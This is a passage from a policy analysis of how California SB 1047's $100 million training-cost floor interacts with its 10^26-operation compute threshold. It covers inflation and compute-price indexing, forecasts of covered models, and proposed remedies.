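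The amount of compute an indexed floor buys grows at the nominal rate plus inflation, which is the real rate. Adding 3 percent inflation to the real rate of 49 percent counts inflation twice, giving a rate of 53 percent and making the floor appear to buy 8.5 times as much compute after five years.

Only the threshold needs adjusting for general inflation. Cloud rental prices are already in current dollars and include any rise in electricity costs or wages. If an analyst raised both the threshold and an observed rental price by 3 percent, the two changes would cancel out and indexing would seem to have no effect.

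### The floor under California's index

SB 1047 based each adjustment on the change in the "annual" index for the year ending on the previous 31 December. The natural reading is to compare one year's average with the next. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *California Consumer Price Index (1955-2026)* (2026) lists averages of 341.951 for 2024 and 352.508 for 2025. The January 2026 floor would therefore have been:

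$100,000,000 × 352.508 / 341.951 = $103,087,300, to the nearest $100

A developer could also have compared December 2025 with December 2024, which gives $103,208,900. The difference of about $120,000 would matter only to a developer whose costs were very close to the floor. If the adjustment also applied to the separate $10 million floor for fine-tuning, that floor would have risen to $10,308,700.

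The California Legislature used nearly identical wording to index the bill's $500 million damage threshold, the amount at which a cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted as a critical harm. Consumer prices suit a damage threshold better than a training-cost threshold, because repair costs tend to rise with general prices. Under the same rule, the damage threshold would have risen to about $515.4 million.

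Statisticians publish each month's prices in the following month, so the index would not have been ready on 1 January 2026. A developer starting a run in the first days of the year could not have calculated the new threshold exactly, but in most cases an estimate would have been good enough.

Missing data can cause more trouble. California's index is a weighted average of the indexes for four metropolitan areas, which rely on prices collected by the federal government. No October prices were collected during the federal shutdown in autumn 2025. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Important Notice Regarding the Publication of the California Consumer Price Index* (2025) said that there would be no October figure and that the department would not give users specific instructions for replacing it.

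SB 1047's rule would still have worked despite this gap, because the department published an annual average. A rule that compared one October with the next could not have been applied in 2025 or 2026. SB 1047's indexing clause had no fallback for a missing index.

The 2027 floor depends on the average for all of 2026. The *Economic Outlook* (2026) in California's May Revision, an update to the governor's budget, forecast 2026 inflation of 4.1 percent, largely because of higher energy prices during the Iran war. That now looks too high. Inflation was 2.9 percent in February, and the California Department of Finance's *Finance Bulletin August 2026* (2026) reports 3.6 percent in April and 3.4 percent in June. Given these figures, inflation would have to average nearly 5 percent in the second half of the year to reach the forecast.

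Later inflation readings for the state's largest cities are well below that. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) measured 3.4 percent in the San Francisco area in August. Its *Consumer Price Index, Los Angeles area* (2026) lists 3.6 percent for August and 3.7 percent for September. A reasonable annual estimate is therefore 3.5 percent, which gives a floor of $106.7 million. The state's 4.1 percent forecast would give $107.3 million.

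The table extends the calculation to later years using the May Revision's forecasts. Its last column gives the break-even rent for an 8-bit H100 run at 40 percent utilisation.

| Floor from January | Inflation in the previous year | Floor | Break-even H100 rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No adjustment yet | $100.0 million | $2.85 |
| 2026 | 3.1% (published) | $103.1 million | $2.94 |
| 2027 | 3.5% (estimate) | $106.7 million | $3.04 |
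| 2028 | 3.1% (forecast) | $110.0 million | $3.13 |
| 2029 | 3.2% (forecast) | $113.5 million | $3.24 |
| 2030 | 3.2% (forecast) | $117.2 million | $3.34 |

Even these small steps can change whether a run is covered when its cost is close to the floor. At the implied H100 rent of $2.95 that EconoTimes reported for 28 November 2026, an 8-bit run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $103.5 million. That is less than half a million dollars above the 2026 floor, so any larger run would have been covered. If the rent stayed the same into January 2027, the new floor would raise the effective cut-off to 1.03 × 10^26 operations. A developer planning a run of 1.02 × 10^26 operations could then avoid coverage by starting in January instead of December.

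A 16-bit run on the same chips would have cost roughly twice the floor in either year, so indexing would not have changed whether it was covered.

### Indexing to the price of compute

A legislature could instead tie the floor to the price of compute:

floor = $100 million × (compute price now / compute price in the base year)

When compute gets cheaper, the floor then falls at the same rate, so the number of operations it buys stays the same. In the $200 million example, with 45 percent nominal gains and 3 percent inflation, the three kinds of floor give these results after five years:

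| Kind of floor | Floor after five years | Operations it buys | Effective cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $100 million | 3.2 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| Indexed to consumer prices | $116 million | 3.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^26 |
| Indexed to compute prices | $16 million | 0.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

The base-year price permanently sets the cut-off. In the second quarter of 2024, at the one-year contract rent for H100s and 40 percent utilisation, $100 million bought 0.6 × 10^26 operations at 16 bits or 1.2 × 10^26 at 8 bits. A floor based on the 16-bit figure would never exempt a model that passed the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but using the 8-bit figure would exempt models between 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^26.

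Such a floor would also stop being a sign of wealth, because many more companies can afford a $16 million training run.

The index would have to follow the price of an operation, which a standard consumer price index would not do well because it tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods. If the basket contained only an H100, whose purchase price fell by 13 percent between 2023 and 2025, the $100 million threshold would have fallen to about $87 million. Epoch AI's measure also includes the switch to better chips. If the threshold had followed that measure in nominal dollars, it would have fallen to about $43 million between early 2023 and the end of 2025.

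Epoch AI's measure would still need changes before a law could use it. If developers switched from 16 to 8 bits at the same utilisation, the cost of 10^26 operations would halve. But the measure adjusts for precision, so the floor would stay the same and buy twice as many operations. A law would have to choose one precision or track which precision developers use.

The data would also have to be more complete and more recent. Epoch AI assigns most chips a single representative price, although actual prices vary with the customer, order size and date. It leaves out some chips, including those Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Its series ends with 2025 because sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete.

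An index of cloud rents would fit SB 1047's cost test better than a consumer price index, but the floor and the cost of a training run would have to be based on the same rents. Between late 2023 and October 2025, SemiAnalysis' broad average of H100 rents fell by 57 percent, while its one-year contract price fell by 43 percent. If the law had indexed the floor to the broad average and a developer had calculated costs from contract prices, the number of operations needed to reach the floor would have fallen by a quarter.

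Annual updates would cause larger errors. SB 1047's formula used the average for the previous year, so the floor in January would reflect prices from about six months earlier, and by December the lag would be about 18 months. The lag hardly matters when consumer prices rise by 3 percent a year. But if compute per dollar improves by 45 percent a year, the floor would buy about 20 percent more operations than intended in January and about 75 percent more by December. If the price of renting compute rose instead, the floor would buy fewer operations than intended.

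A law could remove the lag by setting the floor on the day training starts, using the same compute price that determines the cost of the run. That price then cancels out of the comparison, leaving a fixed number of operations. A legislature can write that number directly into the law, as California did in SB 53, without using a price index.

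## What forecasts show about how many models stay covered

A dollar floor exempts models that use more than 10^26 operations but cost less than the floor to train. In the most detailed projection, developers will have released 235 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2030. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million at the start of 2025 and compute then got cheaper at the rates found in studies of chip prices, the floor would exempt 33 to 50 of those models. If compute rental prices stay at their late-2026 level for another year, it would exempt three or four.

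### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the compute used in each year's largest training run. It multiplies the cost of the computing cluster by the computing speed per dollar of hardware and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030, speed per dollar grows by 30 percent a year, and the run starts at 100 days and gets about 13 percent longer each year. Epoch AI chose these values to continue the historical trend, in which the largest run's compute grows 4.6-fold a year.

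Epoch AI estimates how much compute models below the largest one use from the pattern of 2010 to 2024, when a few models each year came close to the largest run and many were far below it. It adjusts that pattern so that by 2030, 11 models a year use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. In the forecast, the number of notable models grows by 18 percent a year, to 162 in 2030. Epoch AI then draws models at random from the adjusted pattern and counts how many exceed a given threshold.

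The median forecast is 10 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2026, about 30 a year later, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. In the forecast, models above 10^27 operations appear about a year after the first ones above 10^26, and there are more than 100 by 2030.

Epoch AI also models two scenarios that it considers plausible extremes. In the conservative one, investment levels off at $30 billion for the largest cluster, only three models a year come near the largest run, and the count reaches 61 by 2030. In the aggressive one, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion, more than 50 models a year come near the largest run, and the count reaches 528. Epoch AI considers the aggressive scenario's demand for electricity plausible but unlikely. It lowered the cost of the largest cluster in its median scenario from about $300 billion to $200 billion because the first version needed too much power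 in 2030.

The number of models forecast to exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030 depends mainly on how many models developers release and how compute is spread among them. Uncertainty about hardware price-performance makes little difference to the forecast, because Epoch AI is much less certain about investment. Price-performance matters more under a law with a dollar threshold, because it also determines how much compute a developer can use before a model is covered.

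To test the method, Epoch AI fitted a simplified version to data up to 2022 and predicted the number of new models in 2024. The prediction was off by five models on average across four compute thresholds. With data only up to 2019, it was off by 8.5 models, which is a good result for a five-year forecast that started before GPT-3. However, the test did not include the investment and hardware forecasts that the full projection relies on.

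### Kumar and Manning's forecast

A month earlier, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total compute used for all AI work instead of the largest run. They assumed this total would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a published forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, with weights they call subjective. They then assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

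Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, models in a size class ten times larger used about ten times as much compute in total, so each class contained roughly the same number of models. They assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest model would use between 5 and 50 percent of a year's training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different random values.

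The table compares the median counts of models above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI did not state a figure for the start of 2029 in its text, so the figure of 150 is an interpolation.

| Date | Epoch AI | Kumar and Manning | Their 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 10 | 7 | 3–11 |
| End of 2026 | 30 | 24 | 12–38 |
| End of 2027 | 80 | 47 | 27–81 |
| End of 2028 | 150 (interpolated) | 81 | 45–148 |
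| End of 2029 | 235 | No forecast | No forecast |

The forecasts are close until the end of 2026, and then Kumar and Manning's forecast falls about a year behind, probably partly because they assume a smaller share of compute goes to training from 2027. They also expect far fewer very large models, with a median of 27 above 10^27 operations by the end of 2028.

Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement on the early years is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within their 90 percent intervals. But they had fitted the method to data from those years, so the check shows only that it can reproduce past counts.

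Neither forecast counts exactly what SB 1047 would have covered. Both count released models, but the bill's duties began before training, so it would also have covered models that a company kept for its own use. Epoch AI counts a base model and its further-trained versions as one, while the bill could have treated a heavily fine-tuned version as a new covered model. On the other hand, the counts could be too high because, as Kumar and Manning point out for other laws, they include models that developers offer only in countries such as China.

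### Known models above 10^26 operations

The number of known models fit the forecasts well up to mid-2025. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations contains 33, the newest from mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecast rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later, or about 34 by mid-2025 if the rise was steady.

Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI labels the Claude estimate speculative and thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25. A separate Epoch AI table of training costs adds xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at 5 × 10^26. Three models by July is roughly in line with Kumar and Manning's forecast of seven by December.

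The true number could easily be higher. Eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical compute estimate. For several others, Epoch AI inferred the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models of known size, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An underestimate of that size would mean that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, listed at 6.4 × 10^25, is above the compute threshold.

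The size of the largest known training run stopped growing after mid-2025, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest. If it had grown 4.6-fold a year, a run started a year after Grok 4's would have used about 2.3 × 10^27 operations. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is two models above 10^27 operations by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI projected that the first ones would appear that year.

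Companies may have trained larger models without saying so, since they publish fewer details than they used to. But some evidence also suggests that growth slowed. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from existing text. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that pretraining with 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. Such a run would have used around half of them for three months, when the company also needed chips for users and experiments. Reinforcement learning offered similar gains for much less compute.

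In You's forecast, no new pretraining run would reach 10^27 operations until 2027. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so a model could pass a legal threshold somewhat earlier than its pretraining alone would suggest. Even so, the forecasts for 2026 now look about a year too early for the largest models. An earlier forecast by Epoch AI was also too early, though by less. Epoch AI projected that the top models would pass 10^26 operations in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year, but Grok-3 did not come out until February 2025.

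The number of models above a threshold can still grow quickly once the largest models are well past it. Only two models used more than 10^23 operations in 2020, and developers released more than 40 such models in 2023.

### Coverage under both tests

To combine the counts with the cost floor, suppose that $100 million bought exactly 10^26 operations at the start of 2025. If that number grew by 30 percent a year, the floor would equal 3.7 × 10^26 operations at the start of 2030. At 49 percent a year, the higher rate for a floor indexed to inflation, it would equal 7.3 × 10^26. A fixed floor, growing at 45 percent a year in operations, would equal 6.4 × 10^26.

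The forecasts count models by release date, but SB 1047 used prices at the start of training. A model released mid-year, after a 100-day training run and a few months of testing, would have begun training around the start of that year. The calculation therefore applies the cut-off at the start of each year to all models released that year.

The estimate also needs the number of models between 10^26 FLOP and the cut-off, which neither forecast reports. In Epoch AI's forecast, the largest training run grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so the number of models above 10^27 FLOP should trail the number above 10^26 by roughly that long. Linear interpolation then gives 5 models above 10^27 FLOP at the start of 2027, 20 at the start of 2028, 55 at the start of 2029 and 115 at the start of 2030. The 2030 figure is consistent with Epoch AI's statement that there will be more than 100.

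Between 10^26 and 10^27, the calculation spreads each year's models evenly on a logarithmic scale. There are then as many models between 1 and 2 × 10^26 operations as between 2 and 4 × 10^26. That matches Kumar and Manning's finding that each tenfold size class contains about the same number of models. If A is the number of new models above 10^26 and B the number above 10^27, the number covered by both tests is:

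covered = A − (A − B) × log10(cut-off / 10^26)

In 2029, for example, there are 85 new models above 10^26, of which 60 are above 10^27 and 25 are in between. The floor exempts 11 of those 25 if gains are 30 percent a year, and 17 if gains are 49 percent.

The totals of 10, 30, 80 and 235 come from Epoch AI, and every other number in the table is calculated from these assumptions. In the coverage ranges, the first figure assumes gains of 49 percent a year and the second assumes 30 percent. The cut-off ranges use the reverse order. The last column shows a case in which high rents delay the crossing.

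| Year of release | Effective cut-off (× 10^26) | New models above 10^26 | New models covered by both tests | Total by year's end, compute test alone | Total by year's end, both tests | Total, both tests, if 2026 rents persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2026 | 1.3–1.5 | 20 | 17–18 | 30 | 27–28 | 30 |
| 2027 | 1.7–2.2 | 50 | 38–42 | 80 | 65–70 | 80 |
| 2028 | 2.2–3.3 | 70 | 52–58 | 150 | 117–128 | 150 |
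| 2029 | 2.9–4.9 | 85 | 68–74 | 235 | 185–202 | 231–232 |

By the end of 2029, the $100 million floor would have exempted between 14 and 21 percent of the models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The same calculation with Kumar and Manning's median forecasts gives nearly the same share by the end of 2028, when 64 to 70 of their 81 models would meet both the compute and cost tests.

The number of newly exempt models rises to between 12 and 18 in 2028 and then levels off. In Epoch AI's projection, developers move to training runs above 10^27 operations faster than the cut-off rises, so fewer of each year's models are small enough for the floor to exempt them.

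These totals depend heavily on which date's prices are used. If the law applied the early-2030 cut-off to every model, including those trained years earlier, the number of exempt models would double to between 68 and 104.

The floor would also do little to limit a regulator's workload. Kumar and Manning estimate that a law covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Under the two tests in the table, the law would cover 52 to 58 new models in 2028 alone. A dollar floor would keep the number steady only if the price of compute fell about as fast as the largest runs grew.

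If developers release large models more slowly than Epoch AI projected, the floor exempts a larger share, because the cut-off has more time to rise before each group of models starts training. If the counts run a year late, as the record since mid-2025 suggests they might, only 150 models pass 10^26 operations by the end of 2029, but the floor still exempts 32 to 49 of them (22 to 33 percent).

The faster column slightly overstates the effect because Epoch AI's counts assume price-performance grows by 30 percent a year. If it grew by 49 percent, the same investment would buy a training run about twice as large by 2030, so more models would stay above the cut-off.

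### If the 2026 rents persist

Rental prices no longer fit the assumption that 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2025 and get steadily cheaper after that. At the implied H100 rent of late November 2026, an 8-bit run of that size cost about $104 million. The last column of the table shows the case where the cost stays near that level through 2027 and is exactly $100 million at the start of 2028, and then compute gets cheaper again at 30 to 49 percent a year.

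The crossing then comes three years later than in the first case. At the start of 2029, the cut-off is only 1.3 to 1.5 × 10^26, and the floor exempts three or four of that year's 85 models. The floor has more effect later because the cut-off rises to between 1.7 × 10^26 and 2.2 × 10^26 by the start of 2030.

For 16-bit training, which costs about twice as much, the crossing would come between late 2029 and late 2030. The floor would exempt none of the 235 models.

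This case does not account for the low rents of autumn 2025. At the one-year contract price of October 2025, an 8-bit training run had to exceed 1.7 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million. If all 20 models in the 2026 row had started training at that price and precision, the $100 million floor would have exempted three or four of them. A run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 would have cost about $90 million in October 2025 and $155 million in late November 2026.

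Persistent rents therefore affect the result more than the choice between gains of 30 and 49 percent. At the end of 2029, the 49 percent rate exempts 17 more models than the 30 percent rate in the first case, while a three-year delay brings at least 30 exempt models back under the law.

### Which models drop out

The $100 million floor exempts the smaller models above the compute threshold, which mostly come from companies some way behind the leaders. These could include successors to models that Epoch AI lists at between 1 and 4 × 10^25 operations, such as Mistral Large 2 (2.1 × 10^25), Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B (1.8 × 10^25) and the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus (3.6 × 10^25). A compute threshold alone would cover those successors as soon as they passed 10^26 operations.

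For a company that increases its training runs quickly, the $100 million floor only delays coverage. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations for a run at the start of 2025 and doubles the amount each year. Its run at the start of 2027 uses 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which passes the compute threshold but costs less than $100 million whether compute gets cheaper by 30 or 49 percent a year. Its 2028 run uses 3.2 × 10^26 operations, and the law covers it at the 30 percent rate but not at the 49 percent rate. The 2029 run costs more than $100 million at either rate, so the delay is one or two years.

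A company stays exempt as long as it keeps its spending below the threshold. At $90 million per run, it could use 3.3 × 10^26 operations at the start of 2030 if compute gets 30 percent cheaper per year in the sense used here, or 5.8 × 10^26 if it gets 45 percent cheaper. The law would not cover the model from the second run, even though that run would be larger than Grok 4's.

Epoch AI's count probably misses many models of this kind. Its database includes only notable models, and smaller models are less likely to qualify. When Epoch made the projection, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 operations, but only 156 counted as notable. In the median scenario, the average notable model will use about 10^26 operations by 2030, so there could be many more exempt models than the table shows. Models above 10^27 operations are less likely to be missing.

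### The rising cost of the largest runs

The cost of training the most expensive models has been rising further above the $100 million threshold. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated costs for 45 models that were each among the ten largest by training compute at release. The cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 3.1. That estimate covers energy and the share of the hardware's value used up during training.

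When the researchers used cloud rental prices instead, as SB 1047 did, they found that costs grew at a similar rate, 2.6-fold a year, but were about twice as high on average. For a developer that owned its chips, the cost counted under the bill would therefore often have been well above what the developer actually spent.

Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 has a faster rate, with training costs growing 3.5-fold a year and compute for the largest language models growing fivefold. If both rates describe the same models, a dollar buys about 43 percent more training compute each year (5/3.5 = 1.43). That is close to the rates from chip purchase prices, although the calculation doesn't directly use any of the same price series.

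Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $500 million to train, in 2023 dollars. No other model in the same cost table exceeds $50 million, though the table leaves out many recent models, including Claude Opus 4. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year, as in the older trend, a run as far ahead of the field as Grok 4 was would cost about $26 billion at the start of 2030. The $100 million threshold would then fall from a fifth of the largest run's cost to 0.4 percent. At 3.5-fold growth, the run would cost about $140 billion. That rate is unlikely to last that long, because a single run would cost about 70 percent as much as the entire $200 billion cluster in Epoch AI's median scenario.

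The $100 million threshold could exclude the largest models only if their training runs stopped growing while compute kept getting cheaper. If the largest run stayed at Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations, and $100 million had bought 10^26 operations at the start of 2025, a run of that size would fall below the threshold around the start of 2029 if compute per dollar rose 49 percent a year, or in early 2031 if it rose 30 percent. From then on, a law with both cost and compute thresholds would cover no new models, while a compute threshold alone would still cover every new model above 10^26 operations.

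## Arguments over whether the loosening is a fault

A $100 million floor covers the largest models and exempts some of the next largest. Whether that is a fault depends on what the exempt models could do and how small their developers are. Supporters of SB 1047 began to disagree about this as soon as the floor appeared in June 2024.

### The dispute of June 2024

thezvi objected mainly that the old performance test had made the law stricter over time, while the new floor would loosen it. His forecast that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million before the end of 2024 was right for 8-bit training at contract rents for H100s and wrong for 16-bit training.

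He also conceded that the change might not matter much in practice. The biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million, and developers of less capable models already had another way to avoid the bill's requirements. At the time, the bill offered a "limited duty exemption" to developers who could give reasonable assurance that a model had no hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. They could do this by pointing to a stronger model that had already proved harmless. A model that cost $100 million to train in 2026 would be weaker than several such models, so the floor would save its developer only some paperwork.

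That argument works only while the stronger models are harmless. If the largest model had turned out to be hazardous, a developer just behind it could no longer have claimed the exemption by comparing its own model to that one, but the floor would still have kept its model outside the bill. The legislature later removed the limited duty exemption. After that, a company behind the leaders with a run above 10^26 operations had all the duties unless its compute cost less than the floor, so the floor mattered more than thezvi had suggested.

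Other supporters of the bill thought he was exaggerating. They expected dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest models, which the floor does not exempt. If the first dangerous model cost billions of dollars, governments would have years to respond before anyone could build an equally capable one for under $100 million. The floor would be a bigger problem if dangerous models arrived very soon or after a sudden leap in training methods. These supporters considered both unlikely, and thought that in either case an emergency government response would matter more than the details of SB 1047.

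Their reply depends on how many years would pass, which one can estimate from projections made at the time.

### How quickly cheaper equivalents arrive

Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, published projections in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) three months before the floor entered the bill. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every 2.1 years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every 8.4 months.

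With better chips alone, the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from $155 million in 2024 to $30 million in 2029. The cost of matching the capabilities of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would fall much faster, because doing so would also take fewer operations each year. Scharre put that cost at around $10 million by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028. *Certified Safe* similarly forecasts that it will fall below $100,000 before 2030, but it cites Scharre's report for the figures, so it is not an independent estimate.

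The rate of algorithmic progress was very uncertain, with Scharre's 95 percent interval for the halving time running from 5.3 to 13 months. If his rate for chips holds, matching the 2024 model in 2028 could cost from about $80,000 to $3 million, which is at most about 3 percent of the $100 million threshold.

So far, computing has cost more than the hardware half of the projection implied. At Scharre's rate, 10^26 operations would cost about $60 million in late 2026, in 2022 dollars. At the implied H100 rental price in late November, even an 8-bit run cost slightly more than $100 million.

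The algorithmic half of Scharre's projection looks more accurate, though the evidence is thin. He projected that a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would cost $4 million to train in 2024. At the end of that year, DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on V3, which is generally considered at least as capable as the original GPT-4. But Casper and colleagues point out that this figure leaves out the cost of R1, a stronger model whose output DeepSeek used to improve V3. Scharre also warned that progress would spread more slowly if leading companies stopped publishing their methods, and they have since become more secretive.

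Scharre's rates allow a test of the argument that governments would have time. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million when someone trains the first dangerous model. A $1 billion model would then use 10^27 operations, and a $10 billion model would use 10^28. The table shows how long it takes until an equally capable model falls outside each kind of law, calculated from his central rates with a fixed floor.

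| Cost of the first dangerous model | An equivalent costs less than $100 million after | An equivalent needs fewer than 10^26 operations after |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 21 months | 28 months |
| $10 billion | 42 months | 56 months |

The law stops covering equivalent models at the earlier date under SB 1047's two tests, and at the later date under a compute threshold alone. The $100 million floor therefore shortens coverage by 7 to 14 months. Most of the loosening comes from better algorithms, which would also loosen a pure compute threshold. If algorithms improve at the slow end of Scharre's interval, both dates come later and the floor shortens coverage by 15 to 29 months.

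So the supporters were right that there would be a delay, but it may leave legislators little time to act. California took almost two years from the introduction of SB 1047 to have a frontier AI law in force. If the first dangerous model cost $1 billion to train, a legislature working at that speed would close the gap at about the time the first equivalent model costing less than $100 million appeared.

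### What an exempt model could do

A training-cost threshold does not set a fixed limit on what an exempt model can do. In Scharre's projection, a leading model of 2026 costs $1.5 billion to train, and someone could match it for $30 million by 2029. If the 2026 model can help with a cyberattack on a power grid, the 2029 model can too, but a law with a $100 million threshold does not require the 2029 model's developer to write a safety protocol.

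Developers can also improve a model cheaply after the main training stage. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar techniques can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Fine-tuning usually takes only about 1 percent as much compute as the main stage. But developers can use the same techniques on the largest models, and some work better on them, so Heim and Koessler don't expect small models to overtake much larger ones this way. Exempt models would remain less capable than the leading models but would still become more dangerous.

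Scharre argues that cheap models are also more likely to be released openly, because once training costs little enough, someone who can afford it will publish the result for anyone to download. The first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which cost $600,000 to train, was released this way. Safeguards offer little protection once a model is public. Scharre reports that it took 19 hours of training to produce an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2.

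Exempt models may not be dangerous, because society may have adapted by the time they arrive, for example by fixing the software flaws that earlier models found. For this reason, Heim and Koessler treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a compute threshold might need to fall. If defences improve quickly enough, the threshold could stay where it is or rise.

### Whom the floor spares

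The case for the floor is that without one, less wealthy developers reach the compute threshold as the price of compute falls, and each must write safety protocols that a regulator may want to check. Heim and Koessler say this could be a reason to raise a compute threshold, since doing so reduces the burden on developers and the cost of oversight. But cheaper hardware does not change the risk from a model of a given size, so they add that regulators who raise the threshold for this reason accept more risk to society.

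Their point about risk applies to one model at a time. If ten companies can afford a certain model instead of two, it is more likely that one of them will be careless or let someone steal it. The total risk from models of that size therefore probably rises as compute gets cheaper, just when their training costs fall below the threshold and they become exempt.

Scharre projected that 10^26 operations would still cost tens of millions of dollars at the end of the 2020s, and he concluded that a threshold fixed at that number of operations would affect relatively few developers. The developers that the floor protects could therefore include companies that can spend $30 million on one training run. Such a company is much smaller than Google but better funded than a university lab.

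The June 2024 amendment protected very small developers, but mostly by removing the performance test. At Scharre's rates, matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 7 × 10^23 operations by 2029 and cost roughly $200,000. The performance test could have covered a run of that size, although the limited duty exemption would have spared many such developers most of the duties. A plain threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered it. Compared with that threshold, the $100 million floor helps only developers who spend between $30 million and $100 million on a run in 2029.

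*Certified Safe* warns that a regulator who never raised the compute threshold would end up regulating anyone with a few chips, because a capable model would soon cost so little. But the cheap model in that forecast uses far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the threshold would not cover it. The problem would arise only if the regulator kept lowering the threshold to follow algorithmic progress.

A better argument for letting the cut-off rise is that the threshold of 10^26 operations was a precaution, because nobody in 2024 knew what a model of that size could do. Heim and Koessler expect a precautionary threshold to rise as people learn which models are harmless, and a dollar floor raises it without a regulator having to act.

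But the cost floor also raises the threshold when people learn that models of a given size are dangerous. If tests in 2027 showed that models trained with 2 × 10^26 operations can help a novice make a biological weapon, and the price of compute halved a year later, the floor could exempt new models of that size. Scharre saw a reason to keep the threshold at 10^26 even if today's models of that size prove harmless. He estimated that it would take about five years of algorithmic progress before a run of 10^26 operations could match a leading 2028 model trained with 10^28. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would still cover most of the runs that reached that capability sooner.

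The $100 million floor is a flawed way to find dangerous models, because the price of compute has nothing to do with how dangerous a model is. The flaw is smaller than thezvi's "severely weakened" suggests, since a fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The concern about smaller developers is fair, but there are ways to address it without exempting their models completely.

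### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to let either a cost threshold or a compute threshold trigger the law. Casper and colleagues, who take no position on particular bills, recommend separate thresholds mainly because developers can trade money for compute. For example, a developer can pay people a lot to write training text, which uses no compute, or generate it with a model for little money but a lot of compute. If the law counts only one of the two, a developer can shift the project towards the other. Two thresholds also guard against errors and fraud. A company that buys answers from another firm's model may not know how much compute they took, but it will know from the invoice what it paid.

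SB 1047's definition of cost, which included only training compute at market prices, would remove much of this benefit. A developer could spend $200 million on human-written text without raising that figure. Casper and colleagues would count all the technical costs of developing a model, including data and any stronger model used to teach it. They would let developers leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the accounting does not discourage safety testing.

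Either-or triggers stop price erosion completely, but they do nothing for smaller developers.

Another option is to review the thresholds regularly. Casper and colleagues suggest doing so every three or six months. Heim and Koessler suggest checking at least every couple of months whether a compute threshold needs to change. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues argue in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that any compute threshold needs a mechanism for updating it. If compute per dollar grows by 45 percent a year, $100 million buys about 10 percent more compute every three months, so a quarterly review would easily keep up with better chips. Rental prices can change faster, as the B200's did in spring 2026.

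Reviews only help if the reviewer can change the dollar threshold, and SB 1047's state agency could not. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $50 million, so that the $100 million floor exempts every run below 2 × 10^26. An agency with power over both the compute and dollar thresholds could lower the floor to $50 million and cover runs down to 10^26 operations again. If it thought that the smallest developers needed relief, it could instead choose $70 million, which puts the cut-off at 1.4 × 10^26. Either way, the agency would have to decide openly and give reasons.

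If an agency could lower the threshold, industry would lose the assurance that only the legislature could do so. The legislature could restore some of that assurance by barring the agency from setting the threshold below a minimum, say $30 million.

Two governments gave officials broad power over their compute thresholds, and neither used a dollar floor. President Biden's executive order told the Secretary of Commerce to regularly update the technical conditions for reporting, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold to reflect, among other things, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of hardware efficiency rests on a misunderstanding, because more efficient hardware makes a model cheaper to train without making it more capable. A regulator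 following that wording could loosen the rules for much the same reason that a dollar floor does. If an agency gets power over both a compute threshold and a dollar floor, the law should therefore tell it to consider risk and burden separately.

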